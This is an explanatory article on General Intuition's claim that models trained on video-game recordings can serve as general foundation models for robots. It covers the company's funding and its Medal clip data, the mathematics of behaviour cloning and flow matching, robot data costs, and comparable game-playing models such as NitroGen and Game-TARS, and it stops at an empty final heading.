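# General Intuition and the claim that universal foundation models for robots are arriving

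## What did General Intuition announce in July 2026?

General Intuition is an artificial intelligence company in New York that trains models on recordings of people playing video games. It wants other businesses, including game studios and robot makers, to build on those models. In the week of 6 July 2026, its chief executive, Pim de Witte, told the technology news outlet TechCrunch that robotics is roughly where language software was before GPT-3, the general-purpose text model that OpenAI released in 2020. He argued that most robot companies gather data for one machine in one setting, and that a general base model will make much of that work unnecessary. His evidence was a four-legged robot that the company's model steered around an office after a few minutes of training on real-world data. The company did not publicly release a general robot model with the statement.

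### The terms behind the claim

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, translate a menu and shorten a contract, though nobody built it for any one of these tasks.

Adapting such a model often means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a small amount of data for a specific use. Fine-tuning is like the few minutes an experienced car driver needs to get used to a rented van. The driver has to learn the van's size but already knows how traffic works. Zero-shot performance is success without any training on the task, place or body in question, as if the driver took the van straight onto the motorway and managed. A system can be zero-shot in one respect and well trained in another. For example, a delivery robot may cross its first street in Lyon without any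 training on Lyon, but after months of training on its own wheels.

A robot's policy is the part that picks its next movement. It takes in what the robot observes, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a slight left turn, repeatedly as the scene changes. A thermostat has a very simple policy that reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Video game characters have policies too, and a person playing the game acts as the policy for the character they control.

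An embodiment is the body that a policy controls, such as a four-legged robot, a mechanical arm, a drone or a soldier in a shooting game. The same goal requires different commands in each body. One push on a stick moves a game character through a door, while a legged robot needs a coordinated series of movements at every joint.

General Intuition builds two kinds of model, action models and world models. An action model is a large pretrained policy that predicts what to do from what is seen. A world model predicts what will be seen next, given the present scene and an action. If a glass is near the edge of a table, a world model predicts that a nudge will send it to the floor, while an action model predicts the sensible move for somebody who notices the glass, which is probably to push it back. GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, an article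 based on an interview with de Witte, defines an action model as one that generates "optimal" actions. De Witte's own description in the interview, that the models predict "the actions people take inside video games", is more modest and probably more accurate, since many of those actions are bad.

The July statement concerns the action model. According to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*, the team thinks of its world model as a gym where agents can fail with little consequence, and of the agent trained there as the product. MIRA, the company's playable public demonstration, is a world model. The World Economic Forum's short company profile, *General Intuition*, divides the work the same way.

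The terms "action model" and "world model" describe a model's inputs and outputs but reveal little about what it has learned, so the distinction is less clear inside a capable system. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to goal-directed tasks of several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. If General Intuition's action model becomes as general as de Witte expects, it will therefore contain a world model of some kind, even if nobody trained one separately.

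### What de Witte said

De Witte summed up his case that week in a sentence that Ray and Scott quote in *Robots Got a Base Model and a Ticker Symbol*: "The generalization of the model itself is the product." Generalisation here is a model's ability to handle situations that were not in its training data. So the company means to sell that ability, not a robot or a finished skill such as folding laundry.

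According to a paraphrase by the technology news site Silicon Canals, General Intuition also argues that robotics is stuck in a pre-GPT-3 phase, in which each company collects its own private dataset for individual embodiments, environments and robots. The company says most of that work will become redundant once a general base exists. This base would supply spatial-temporal reasoning, the company's term for predicting how things move through space and time and acting on the prediction.

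The announcement combines a forecast about an industry, a description of one company's model and a report of a demonstration. These need to be assessed separately, because evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

The forecast is the boldest of them and the hardest to check, because neither account gives a date for it or a measure for judging it later. Silicon Canals attributes two versions to the company: a stronger one, that most of the data gathering will become redundant, and a weaker one, that a general base will reduce the need for hundreds of thousands or millions of hours of real-world data. The weaker version predicts little, since any useful pretrained model will save its users some data. The stronger one implies that the datasets Tesla, Figure and other robot makers are now paying to build will lose much of their value. General Intuition's own conduct fits the weaker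 version better. i-SCOOP reports that the company chooses its early customers partly for the useful real-world data they bring, which it would have little reason to do if it expected such data to become worthless.

General Intuition describes the model as a single system for many embodiments and environments, both virtual and physical, trained on millions of hours of play. De Witte told a reporter that it works on anything a person can control with a game controller or a keyboard and mouse. That covers many machines, and the company has tried the model on drones and in driving games as well as on the four-legged robot. It does not obviously cover a robotic hand with a dozen or more joints, which people don't control with a gamepad. "Universal" is therefore a stronger word than his description supports, at least for robots that mainly handle objects.

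The company also demonstrated a robot moving through an office using only a front camera, after fine-tuning its game-trained model on eight minutes of real-world robot data. Ray and Scott compare those eight minutes with the hundreds of thousands of hours that the older approach needed. The comparison is not quite like for like, since the model had already trained on millions of hours of games. If the saving holds up, it is in time spent with robots, which is more expensive than time spent in games. Silicon Canals calls the test "suggestive, not conclusive", and that seems right. One robot in an office is evidence that something learned in games can carry over to a machine. Showing that other companies' data will lose its value would take tests on many more machines, and on tasks other than navigation.

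### The company and its sister firm

General Intuition depends on Medal, a service that lets players record and share short clips of their games. Medal dates from 2018, according to GamesBeat's *Medal appoints Ken Colton as CEO following General Intuition spin-off*. Its software runs in the background during play and can detect and save exciting moments. More than 17 million people use it each month. It earns most of its money from advertising and some from subscriptions, and de Witte said in late 2025 that it was profitable.

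The clips turned out to be worth more than the advertising because De Witte's team has both the video and a record of what the player did at each moment, and an action model needs the two together for training. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered $500 million for the data and the company turned it down. i-SCOOP reports that OpenAI was interested in acquiring Medal itself in early 2025.

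De Witte, a Dutch entrepreneur who ran a private server for the online game RuneScape as a teenager, left the top job at Medal to lead General Intuition. His co-founders are Eloi Alonso, Adam Jelley and Vincent Micheli. The company's researchers previously built the world models IRIS and Diamond, and GAIA-2, a generative model for automated driving. General Intuition had 25 people in June 2026, compared with 65 at Medal.

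Sources disagree about how General Intuition and Medal are related, but the better-supported account is that they share a parent company. i-SCOOP says General Intuition was "spun out" of Medal, as does the episode description for Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition* (2025), a podcast interview with de Witte. Medal's blog refers to it as "our research lab". In 2025, GamesBeat used "spin-off" in a headline and "sister company" in the article itself. Its June 2026 interview is the most explicit, stating that General Intuition "was not spun out of Medal" and that both operate under a shared parent company. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) describes the same structure three months later.

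The distinction may matter less in daily business than it sounds. Ken Colton, who succeeded de Witte at Medal, told GamesBeat that Medal's main objective was to grow, and that General Intuition had "handed over" that objective. As Medal gains players, they make more clips that can be used as training data. General Intuition has since added a second source, a platform called Nerve that pays gamers to produce data and give feedback on the company's models.

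### Funding and dates

The company announced three rounds of funding within a year. The second has caused some confusion because it became public about five months after it closed. On 18 June 2026, Dina described the company as still raising $300 million at a valuation of $2 billion. A week later, Pascoe (2026) reported in *Dutch AI firm General Intuition raises $320 million in new round* that the company had in fact raised $320 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, in a round completed in January. The company had therefore had the money behind the July statement for about half a year.

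Sources also differ on who led that round. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) names General Catalyst. GamesBeat, which interviewed de Witte, names Khosla Ventures, as does i-SCOOP. The Robot Report also says General Intuition was founded in 2015, which would make it older than Medal and contradicts all the other accounts. The investors included Jeff Bezos and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Most of the new capital was for computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave to train the next version of the model.

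By late August, the Dutch site IO+ was reporting that a further investment of about $200 million was being arranged (*AI-bedrijf General Intuition stevent af op $6 miljard*, 2026). *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) gave the final terms on 29 September.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General Intuition announces a seed round of $133.7 million | GamesBeat |
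| January 2026 | It closes a round of $320 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion | GamesBeat |
| 25 June 2026 | The January round becomes public | Pascoe |
| Week of 6 July 2026 | De Witte makes the statement about general robot models | Silicon Canals |
| 29 September 2026 | It announces $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, led by Valor Equity Partners | Mobilegamer.biz |

The valuation rose to about 2.7 times its January level in roughly eight months. The increase reflects what investors expect, but it adds little evidence for the company's technical claims, because only the company and a few chosen partners could run the model for most of that time.

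### What customers can use

General Intuition does not plan to build robots. De Witte wants it to supply models that other companies put into their own products, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. "We're not gonna build a self-driving car company," he said, according to i-SCOOP. He wants to make it ten times easier for somebody else to build one. If the July forecast is right and every robot maker needs the same general base, the company that supplies it can earn money from all of them. The plan also depends on robot makers being willing to rely on an outside model for the most important part of their machines, which Silicon Canals treats as an open question.

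Customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which Latent Space sums up as "frames in, actions out". The customer's software sends images of what the robot or character sees, and the model returns the next move. The first customers wanted it to replace behaviour trees, the hand-written decision rules that drive many game characters and break easily when something unexpected happens. Another early use was in robots that a person could steer with a controller.

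In June 2026 the company said it had brought its first partners in games, simulation and robotics onto the API, and would work with only a few companies before releasing the model. Neither GamesBeat nor i-SCOOP names the partners, but i-SCOOP says the uses include testing robots in a digital copy of a factory floor, running humanlike opponents inside games, and sending four-legged robots into hazardous places.

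At that time, the company planned a broader API release by the end of the summer. The 29 September release was narrower. Takahashi wrote that the company was starting to make models available, and Mobilegamer.biz reported a waitlist for partners who want early access. Announcing the new funding, De Witte described the models as able to act in real time in environments they have never seen. That is a claim about zero-shot performance in new environments, and it doesn't cover how much fine-tuning each new robot body needs. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no wider release, so a robot maker that wants to test the claim on its own machine still has to apply for access.

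## Why are robots trained task by task, and how does a general robot model differ?

Most robots at work today do one job in one place. A welding arm in a car plant repeats the same path all day because an engineer set the path, the position of the car body and the timing of each weld in advance. The arm's controller, the program that turns this plan into motor commands, does not need to recognise the car as long as every car stops in the same spot.

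Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, defends this way of working in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He points out that engineers can test each module of such a system separately and can often guarantee that it works. But the guarantee covers only the conditions they planned for. If a supplier changes the shape of a bracket, or the conveyor delivers it two centimetres further left, somebody may have to reprogram the arm.

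Machine learning made robots somewhat more adaptable, since a policy that learns from camera images can cope with small changes in position or lighting. But developers still tended to train one policy per task. The investor Falkoff (2025) notes in *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?* that they did so even with Diffusion Policy, a flexible method that generates robot movements much as image generators produce pictures.

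A policy of this kind might fold towels well with one pair of arms and one camera. If someone moves the camera, the same towel produces different pixels. If someone fits a longer gripper, the old command closes the fingers in the wrong place. If someone hands the robot a shirt, nothing in its training shows what to do with the sleeves. In each case, developers usually record new demonstrations and train the policy again.

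### Learning by copying

The usual way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the actions that demonstrators took in the same situations. The training data are recorded pairs of an observation o, such as a camera image, and the action a that the demonstrator took at that moment. For any observation, the policy π gives each possible action a probability, π(a|o). Training adjusts the policy to make this average over all N pairs as small as possible:

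L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a|o)

If the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Language models train on the same loss, with the next word in place of the action. The method is popular partly because a person can fold some towels instead of defining a good fold mathematically. But the loss doesn't measure success, so the policy copies a clumsy demonstration as faithfully as a skilful one.

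A low loss on the recordings doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a robot's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a robot carrying a cup drifts a centimetre off course. The demonstrator never drifted there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back, and the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how badly errors can compound when a robot learns from demonstrations. For example, a policy might err with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrator visited, on a task of T steps where each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first error, so an error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected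 total loss is then at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2, which is within the standard bound of εT².

For example, a robot that takes 50 actions a second for 20 seconds takes 1,000 steps. If it makes one error per 10,000 steps and each error affects only its own step, it loses a tenth of a step per run on average. If the first error ruined the rest of the run, the average loss would be about 50 steps, because roughly one run in ten would fail and lose, on average, half its steps. Doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple that loss.

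Researchers are still studying how often this worst case applies. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that fairly ordinary assumptions are enough to avoid it. If the same policy acts at every step and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the total error of behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss grows only in proportion to T.

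Learning by copying is also harder for robots than the success of chatbots might suggest. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. When actions are discrete choices, such as the words a language model picks, errors grow at most polynomially. One intuitive reason is that a language model can pick exactly the right word, while a joint angle is nearly always slightly off.

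The classic remedy is to collect corrective data. In the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues, the half-trained policy takes control, the expert marks the right action in each situation it reaches, and the developer adds these pairs to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the data cover the policy's own mistakes. The extra harm from the policy's errors is then about uTε, where u is the harm a single wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows in proportion to T. When the mistake can't be undone, as when the robot has dropped a glass, u can be as large as T and the method brings no improvement. Two of the first tests used the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

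DAgger requires an expert to attend to a failing robot for many rounds. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two less demanding methods can also prevent errors from growing exponentially. The first adds small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include recoveries. The second has the robot predict several actions at once and carry them out without new observations, which works if the robot is stable by itself.

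### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model also learns by copying, but it starts from a model already trained on images and text, so it can recognise a vegetable peeler and connect it with the word "peeler" before it is trained on any robot data. π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a good example because its paper (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly every step from instruction to movement. The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. About 4 billion are in a backbone that began as Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, and 860 million are in an "action expert" that produces the movements.

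Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot to peel vegetables. A separate language policy first picks a smaller step, such as "pick up the peeler". The prompt combines this step with the overall task, a target speed, a quality score of 5 out of 5 and a note that the run should contain no mistakes. These labels let the developers train on slow and botched runs as well as good ones. When they trained laundry-folding versions on larger and lower-quality datasets, the versions with labels kept improving, while those without could get worse.

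Up to four robot cameras supply the images. Software resizes each image to 448 by 448 pixels, and an encoder converts it into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format the backbone uses for words. Up to six earlier frames, taken a second apart, show what has just happened. The model also receives the current joint positions as tokens. A world model can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, perhaps with the gripper closed around the peeler.

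The backbone processes all of this, and the action expert uses the result to generate a chunk of 50 actions at once. Most of the company's robots take 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 actions before it switches to a new chunk based on new images. Carrying out more of each chunk would make the movement smoother, but the robot would react later if the peeler rolled away.

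The action expert generates these chunks by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a movement in a few steps. If the peeler lies behind a bowl, and demonstrators reached around the bowl on the left about as often as on the right, a model trained to minimise squared error with a single best guess would learn the average and drive the gripper into the bowl. Flow matching avoids this. Some earlier models also avoided it by dividing each movement into numbered bins and predicting the bins one by one, like words, but that is slow for a robot that needs 50 commands a second.

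In training, the developer takes a recorded chunk A, random noise z of the same size and a random number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

x = (1 − τ)z + τA

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network v receives the mixture x, the number τ and the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, A − z. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

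L = average of ‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − z)‖²

*ScaleVLA* (2026), a description of a 552-billion-parameter robot model, gives the objective in this form. When the robot is running there is no recording to aim for, so the action expert starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a small distance δ in the predicted direction:

x ← x + δ · v(x, τ, o)

π0.7 takes five such steps, so δ is 0.2. If the noise for one joint happens to be −0.4 and the right value is 0.6, the direction is 1.0, and the five steps lead through −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6. With the bowl in the way, the first predicted direction is a blend of left and right. As the noise fades, the prediction leans towards whichever route the half-formed movement already resembles, and the gripper goes around one side. Flow matching is still a form of behaviour cloning, since its loss approximately optimises the same log-probability of the recorded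 actions.

The finished chunk is a list of target positions for the joints. For each joint, a simple controller compares the target with the measured angle, drives the motor harder when the gap is large, and damps the motion to prevent overshoot. If the prompt specifies hand positions instead, another program first calculates the joint angles needed to reach them. Zhang and colleagues point out that low-level controllers of this kind make the robot stable in the sense their proof requires, which helps to explain why chunks work so well in practice. While the robot carries out one chunk, the model computes the next from newer images. Its training included simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds to keep the motion smooth from one chunk to the next.

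### One model for many bodies

A single arm with a gripper may need seven numbers per action, while two arms on a wheeled base with a lifting torso need 18. For *π0*, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave every robot 18 action slots and filled the unused ones with zeros. They also masked out the image slots of missing cameras. This let them train one model on seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, along with public data from 22 robots. *ScaleVLA* also gives the network the robot's identity as an input and leaves unused slots out of the loss, and *CogACT2* (2026) describes similar masks.

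Padding lets one model take data from different robots, but the same number can still mean different things on different machines. A value of 0.3 in the fourth slot may bend one robot's elbow and turn another's wrist. A common alternative is to describe the movement of the hand instead of the joints. "Two centimetres forward" means much the same on any arm, and each robot's own software can work out the joint angles.

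A shared format isn't enough either. *LAP*, by Zha, Hancock and colleagues at Princeton and Physical Intelligence, found that existing models rarely work on a new robot without further training, even if only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera has changed. The team suspects the cause is how developers adapt the vision-language model. Long strings of motor values are unlike anything in its original training, so learning to predict them can damage the general knowledge that should carry over to a new robot.

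Language-Action Pre-training (LAP) writes a robot's movements as text. A script takes a recorded stretch of motion, calculates how far the hand moved and turned overall, rounds the numbers and fills in a template to produce sentences like "move forward 3cm, tilt forward 30 degrees". This means nobody has to label the motions manually. Half of the sentences describe the motion relative to the robot's base and half relative to its hand, and the prompt specifies which.

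The resulting model, LAP-3B, has a backbone that learns to predict these sentences as any language model would, and a small action expert that learns the exact movements by flow matching. The researchers stop the action expert's training from altering the backbone, so the backbone learns only from predicting text. When the robot is running, writing sentences would be too slow, so the action expert produces commands directly, at 25 hertz on a single graphics card.

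The team tested LAP-3B without fine-tuning on three robots missing from its training data: a Kinova arm with seven joints, a YAM arm with six, and a Franka arm with a new gripper and camera position. Each robot attempted two tasks 20 times. The tasks included pouring from a bowl and pulling a tissue out of a box. Counting only complete successes, LAP-3B succeeded in 52% of trials on average, while five published models scored zero. One of the five was a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 that had done well on a robot it was trained for.

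The zeros overstate the method's advantage, because the published models also had different training data. A fairer comparison is with models that the team trained on the same data with the same architecture, changing only how they represented actions. The best of these succeeded about half as often as LAP-3B, which is still a large difference for a change in format. The gap was much smaller in a test on recordings from unseen robots, where LAP-3B's error in predicting actions was only about 10% lower than its closest rival's. This small advantage per step may have led to twice the success rate because errors compound over the course of a task.

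The result covers a narrow range of bodies, since all three were single arms working at a table, and the Franka is the same kind of arm as in DROID, one of the training datasets. With 120 trials, the 52% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Harder tasks, such as hanging a roll of tape on a rack, still required fine-tuning, although LAP-3B needed about 40% as many demonstrations as competing models. But the bodies were new to the model, which is rare. π0.7, for instance, folded shirts on arms for which it had no folding data, but it had already trained on those arms with other tasks.

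### What an hour of robot data costs

A general model needs recordings from many robots, tasks and places. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while software records the images and motor positions. Goldberg compares it to puppeteering. The work takes skill but can be very dull. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

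An hour of teleoperation yields much less than an hour of data. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, or 38 attempts at a task. One person doing the tasks by hand on camera recorded about 45 minutes per hour, or 214 attempts. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per teleoperated demonstration, including resetting the scene, so 150 took two hours. Teleoperation falls further behind on harder tasks. In *RoboPaint* (2026), it took 2.6 times as long as recording a person for simple pick-and-place work, and up to 5.3 times as long for jobs such as folding clothes.

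The equipment is expensive as well. *HumanScale* (2026) puts the price of an ALOHA-type station, a two-armed design known for being cheap, at about $20,000. The best public estimate of the full cost comes from a newsletter on Chinese industry, *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (July 2026), and is based on company filings and press visits. One busy station at the robot maker AgiBot's data centre produced about 36 minutes of data a day. At that rate, an hour of data costs 740–890 yuan in wages and wear on the robot. The average across the building seems to have been nearer seven minutes per robot per day, which raises the cost to 4,000–4,800 yuan. Buyers pay 500–1,000 yuan an hour, or very roughly $70–$150. These figures depend on guesses about how long a robot lasts and how much data AgiBot keeps private, but even the favourable case leaves little or no profit.

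Large datasets are also smaller than they sound. AgiBot World, an open collection, has about a million recordings, but they average under 11 seconds and total 2,976 hours. The table compares it with other data sources.

| Data | Approximate size in hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World, open robot data | 3,000 | *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* |
| Robot demonstrations behind π0 | 10,000 | Black and colleagues |
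| Package sorting by Ambi's robots (22 years) | 190,000 | Goldberg |
| HumanNet, video of human activity | 1 million | *HumanScale* |
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model (100,000 years) | 880 million | Goldberg |

The last row shows how long a person would need to read or view everything, and a rough calculation supports it. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take about 114,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute.

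Goldberg compares these 100,000 years with the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of, about one year long, and concludes that a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years at current rates. This is more a provocation than a forecast, since collection is speeding up and he expects working robots to gather much of the missing data themselves. Robot models also learn a good deal from text and images, so they may not need 100,000 years of robot data.

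Nobody has established how much data general robot models need. The executive who runs AgiBot's data collection estimates 100 million hours for general ability on the level of GPT-3.5, though he has a commercial interest in data being scarce. At the going price, that much data would cost 50 to 100 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion to $15 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The number of robots required is a bigger obstacle. If each robot collected 36 minutes of data a day, it would take about 460,000 robots working every day for a year.

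The variety of training data matters at least as much as its volume. Ambi's 22 years of data far exceed any teleoperated collection, but they mostly show robots handling packages. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 got much worse at short tasks it had never trained on. Removing a random fifth did far less damage. New tasks, rooms and objects are also the hardest things to supply in a data centre, because somebody has to build each scene and reset it after every attempt.

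Developers are therefore looking for data that doesn't require a robot. Goldberg writes that simulation works well for machines that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a glass slips. Video of people at work is cheap and varied, but it lacks motor commands, so software has to estimate them from hand movements. Game recordings like General Intuition's include the player's control inputs, though those inputs steer a character on a screen.

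## How can recordings of video games teach a model to act?

An ordinary video of a game shows what happened on the screen but not which controls the player used. If the view swings left, the player may have moved the mouse, or an explosion may have knocked the character sideways. If nothing changes, the player may have let go of the controls or may be pulling the trigger of an empty gun. An action label resolves this ambiguity by recording the player's control input at that moment. The labelled video then has the same form as a teleoperated robot demonstration, so developers can use it for behaviour cloning.

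### From three seconds of play to a loss

Suppose a player runs down a corridor for two seconds, then spends one second turning left through a doorway. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used a rate of 20 frames per second for an open game-playing model in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. At that rate, the recording has 60 frames, each with its own input. The player holds W, the key for moving forward, in all 60 frames and also moves the mouse left in the last 20.

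The loss is the same as for a robot policy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, having seen the frames so far, gave to the player's real input. With some invented probabilities, three moments from the clip might look like this:

| Time | On screen | Player's input | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Empty corridor | W | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2.00 s | Doorway on the left | W and mouse left | 0.20 | 1.61 |
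| 2.05 s | View turning left | W and mouse left | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 0.59, and nearly all of it comes from the moment the player turned. If training raises the probability of turning at the doorway from 0.20 to 0.60, the loss there falls from 1.61 to 0.51. After many such clips, the model tends to turn into doorways, even though no one has labeled them.

A keyboard and mouse allow too many combinations to treat each as a separate choice. Yue and colleagues therefore split every action into eight parts: four for keys, two for the mouse's movement and two for its buttons. A small network predicts the parts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. The probability of the whole action is the product of the parts' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses. At the doorway, a probability of 0.80 for W and 0.25 for the mouse movement gives 0.20 for the two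 together. Their losses of 0.22 and 1.39 add up to 1.61, which is the loss for a probability of 0.20.

The largest model in the study has 1.2 billion parameters and can choose an action 40 times a second during play on one consumer graphics card.

### What Medal records

General Intuition has far more of this kind of data than any published project. Medal's users have shared billions of action-labelled clips, according to GamesBeat. A player typically presses a button after something interesting happens, and the software saves roughly the last 30 seconds.

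Published counts of the clips differ. Latent Space put the collection at 3.8 billion clips in late 2025. Medal has said its users would capture more than 2.5 billion in one year, while Newcomer Pod's *This AI Was Trained on a Billion Video Game Clips* (2026) gives about one billion a year. The two annual figures may differ because one counts every clip players capture and the other only those they upload. If all 3.8 billion clips lasted 30 seconds, they would total about 32 million hours. General Intuition describes its training data only as millions of hours, so it may be using just part of the collection.

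To protect players' privacy, Medal's app translates key presses into labels such as "jump" or "rudder-left" on the player's own computer and then discards the originals, as the company explains in a technical post. This helps with training because two players who jump with different keys get the same label. But a label can also lose information. "Turn left" could mean a glance or a full spin, and the post doesn't explain how Medal stores mouse movement.

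That detail matters because de Witte's main argument for game data depends on the mouse. In a first-person game, moving the mouse turns the character's view, so the recording shows where the player chose to look before acting. De Witte told GamesBeat that players are "simulating eye movement" with their hands, and that even a camera on somebody's forehead would not capture this. On the Latent Space podcast, he contrasted this with video of everyday life, where a developer has to estimate the person's pose, then infer the action, and then guess where the eyes were looking, losing information at each step.

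The argument that mouse movement shows a player's attention is strongest for first-person shooters, where players tend to keep whatever matters near the middle of the screen. Even then, they can glance at a map in the corner without moving the mouse. In a racing game, the camera mostly follows the car, so it shows less about where the player is looking. Mouse movement is therefore a rough record of attention, though it is still more than most video provides.

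### The trouble with highlights

Players mostly save their best moments. GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $133.7M in record deal* describes each clip as a highlight. Suppose a player charges alone into a room of four opponents twenty times, dies nineteen times and uploads the one success. A policy trained on that clip learns to charge, but the clip doesn't show that charging usually fails.

When GamesBeat raised this objection, de Witte called it shallow. He said the company has access to all sorts of data, and that starting with a very large dataset and improving it is better than starting with a small one and facing the same problems. A few months earlier, he had presented the skew as a strength, telling Latent Space that the dataset's baseline is "peak human performance" and that this is why the company's agents sometimes do things that look superhuman.

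He is right to start with a large and varied dataset, since a company can filter it, while a small dataset may not contain the needed situations. But size doesn't correct a skew, so a billion successful charges are as misleading as a thousand. The policy also needs examples of failure that are identifiable as failures. De Witte told Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs* that game data makes it possible to "separate a good action from a bad action". If so, the company could label its clips by quality, as Physical Intelligence does with its robot data. A 30-second clip also contains some ordinary play before the highlight, and Nerve, the company's paid data platform, can collect what the clips lack. Even Vinod Khosla, whose firm co-led the company's first funding round, told Sources that it is unclear which data will prove most valuable.

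Outsiders can't check how much these measures help, because General Intuition has disclosed little about the model. It has not published the following:

- the model's size and architecture
- the exact number of training hours
- the share of clips with usable labels
- the mix of games in the training data.

De Witte has said that the company needs one or two orders of magnitude less data than the largest language models, but this is too vague to fill these gaps. He has also shown Latent Space an agent that learned purely by imitation, took only frames as input and played against people in real time. An early version had a four-second memory. Measured results are available only for similar models from other developers.

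### What other game models have achieved

The closest public counterpart is NitroGen, an open model from the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. It has 500 million parameters and plays with a virtual gamepad. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team got labels without recording anybody, by using videos in which players show a picture of their controller in a corner, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team collected 71,000 hours of such videos, located the controller in each and trained a neural network to detect the button presses and joystick positions. They then hid the controller picture so that the model could not get the labels from it.

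The team also discarded stretches in which players were idle for more than half the time, because training on them had made the model too passive. That left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, with over a third of the hours coming from 15 games.

Magne and colleagues tested whether this training helps with an unfamiliar game. For each of two games, they trained a model without that game, fine-tuned it on the game and compared it with an identical model trained on that game alone. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of data for fine-tuning, the pretrained model's success rate was 52% higher in combat, 25% higher in navigation and 5% higher in tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%.

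The 52% is also the best case. Averaged over different amounts of data, the gain was 25% in this game and 10% in the other, a top-down dungeon game whose style is rarer in the training data. Pretraining thus helped most with skills that many games share, such as dodging and finding a path through a space. That is fairly good news for a company whose first robot demonstration was about navigation, but it suggests that pretraining would help much less with unusual tasks.

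NitroGen also reacts to only a single frame, because adding earlier ones brought no benefit, and it can't follow instructions or plan far ahead. The researchers paused the games while the model computed its next move, which they couldn't do with the world around a robot.

*Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, provides better evidence that experience in one game helps in another. Many earlier agents used commands designed for a single game, so their data were of little use elsewhere. The model reduces almost every action to three operations: moving the mouse by a certain distance, clicking a mouse button and pressing keys. General Intuition relies on the same idea for its own model.

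With little training data, this format did worse in the building game Minecraft than a format with more convenient commands. But it allowed the developers to add 200 billion tokens of data from other games, and the success rate in Minecraft then rose from 42% to 65%. Adding image and text data and records of other computer tasks raised it to 72%. The comparison shows that data from other games can be useful, although it doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

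Even when games share a format for actions, the same action can have different effects, as it can when one model controls several robots. A key may open a door in one game and throw a grenade in another, and the same mouse movement may turn the view by ten degrees or by ninety. The ByteDance team therefore swapped keys at random during training and told the model what each key now did. They also multiplied mouse movements by random factors, so that the model had to work out the sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements.

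### How much more data helps

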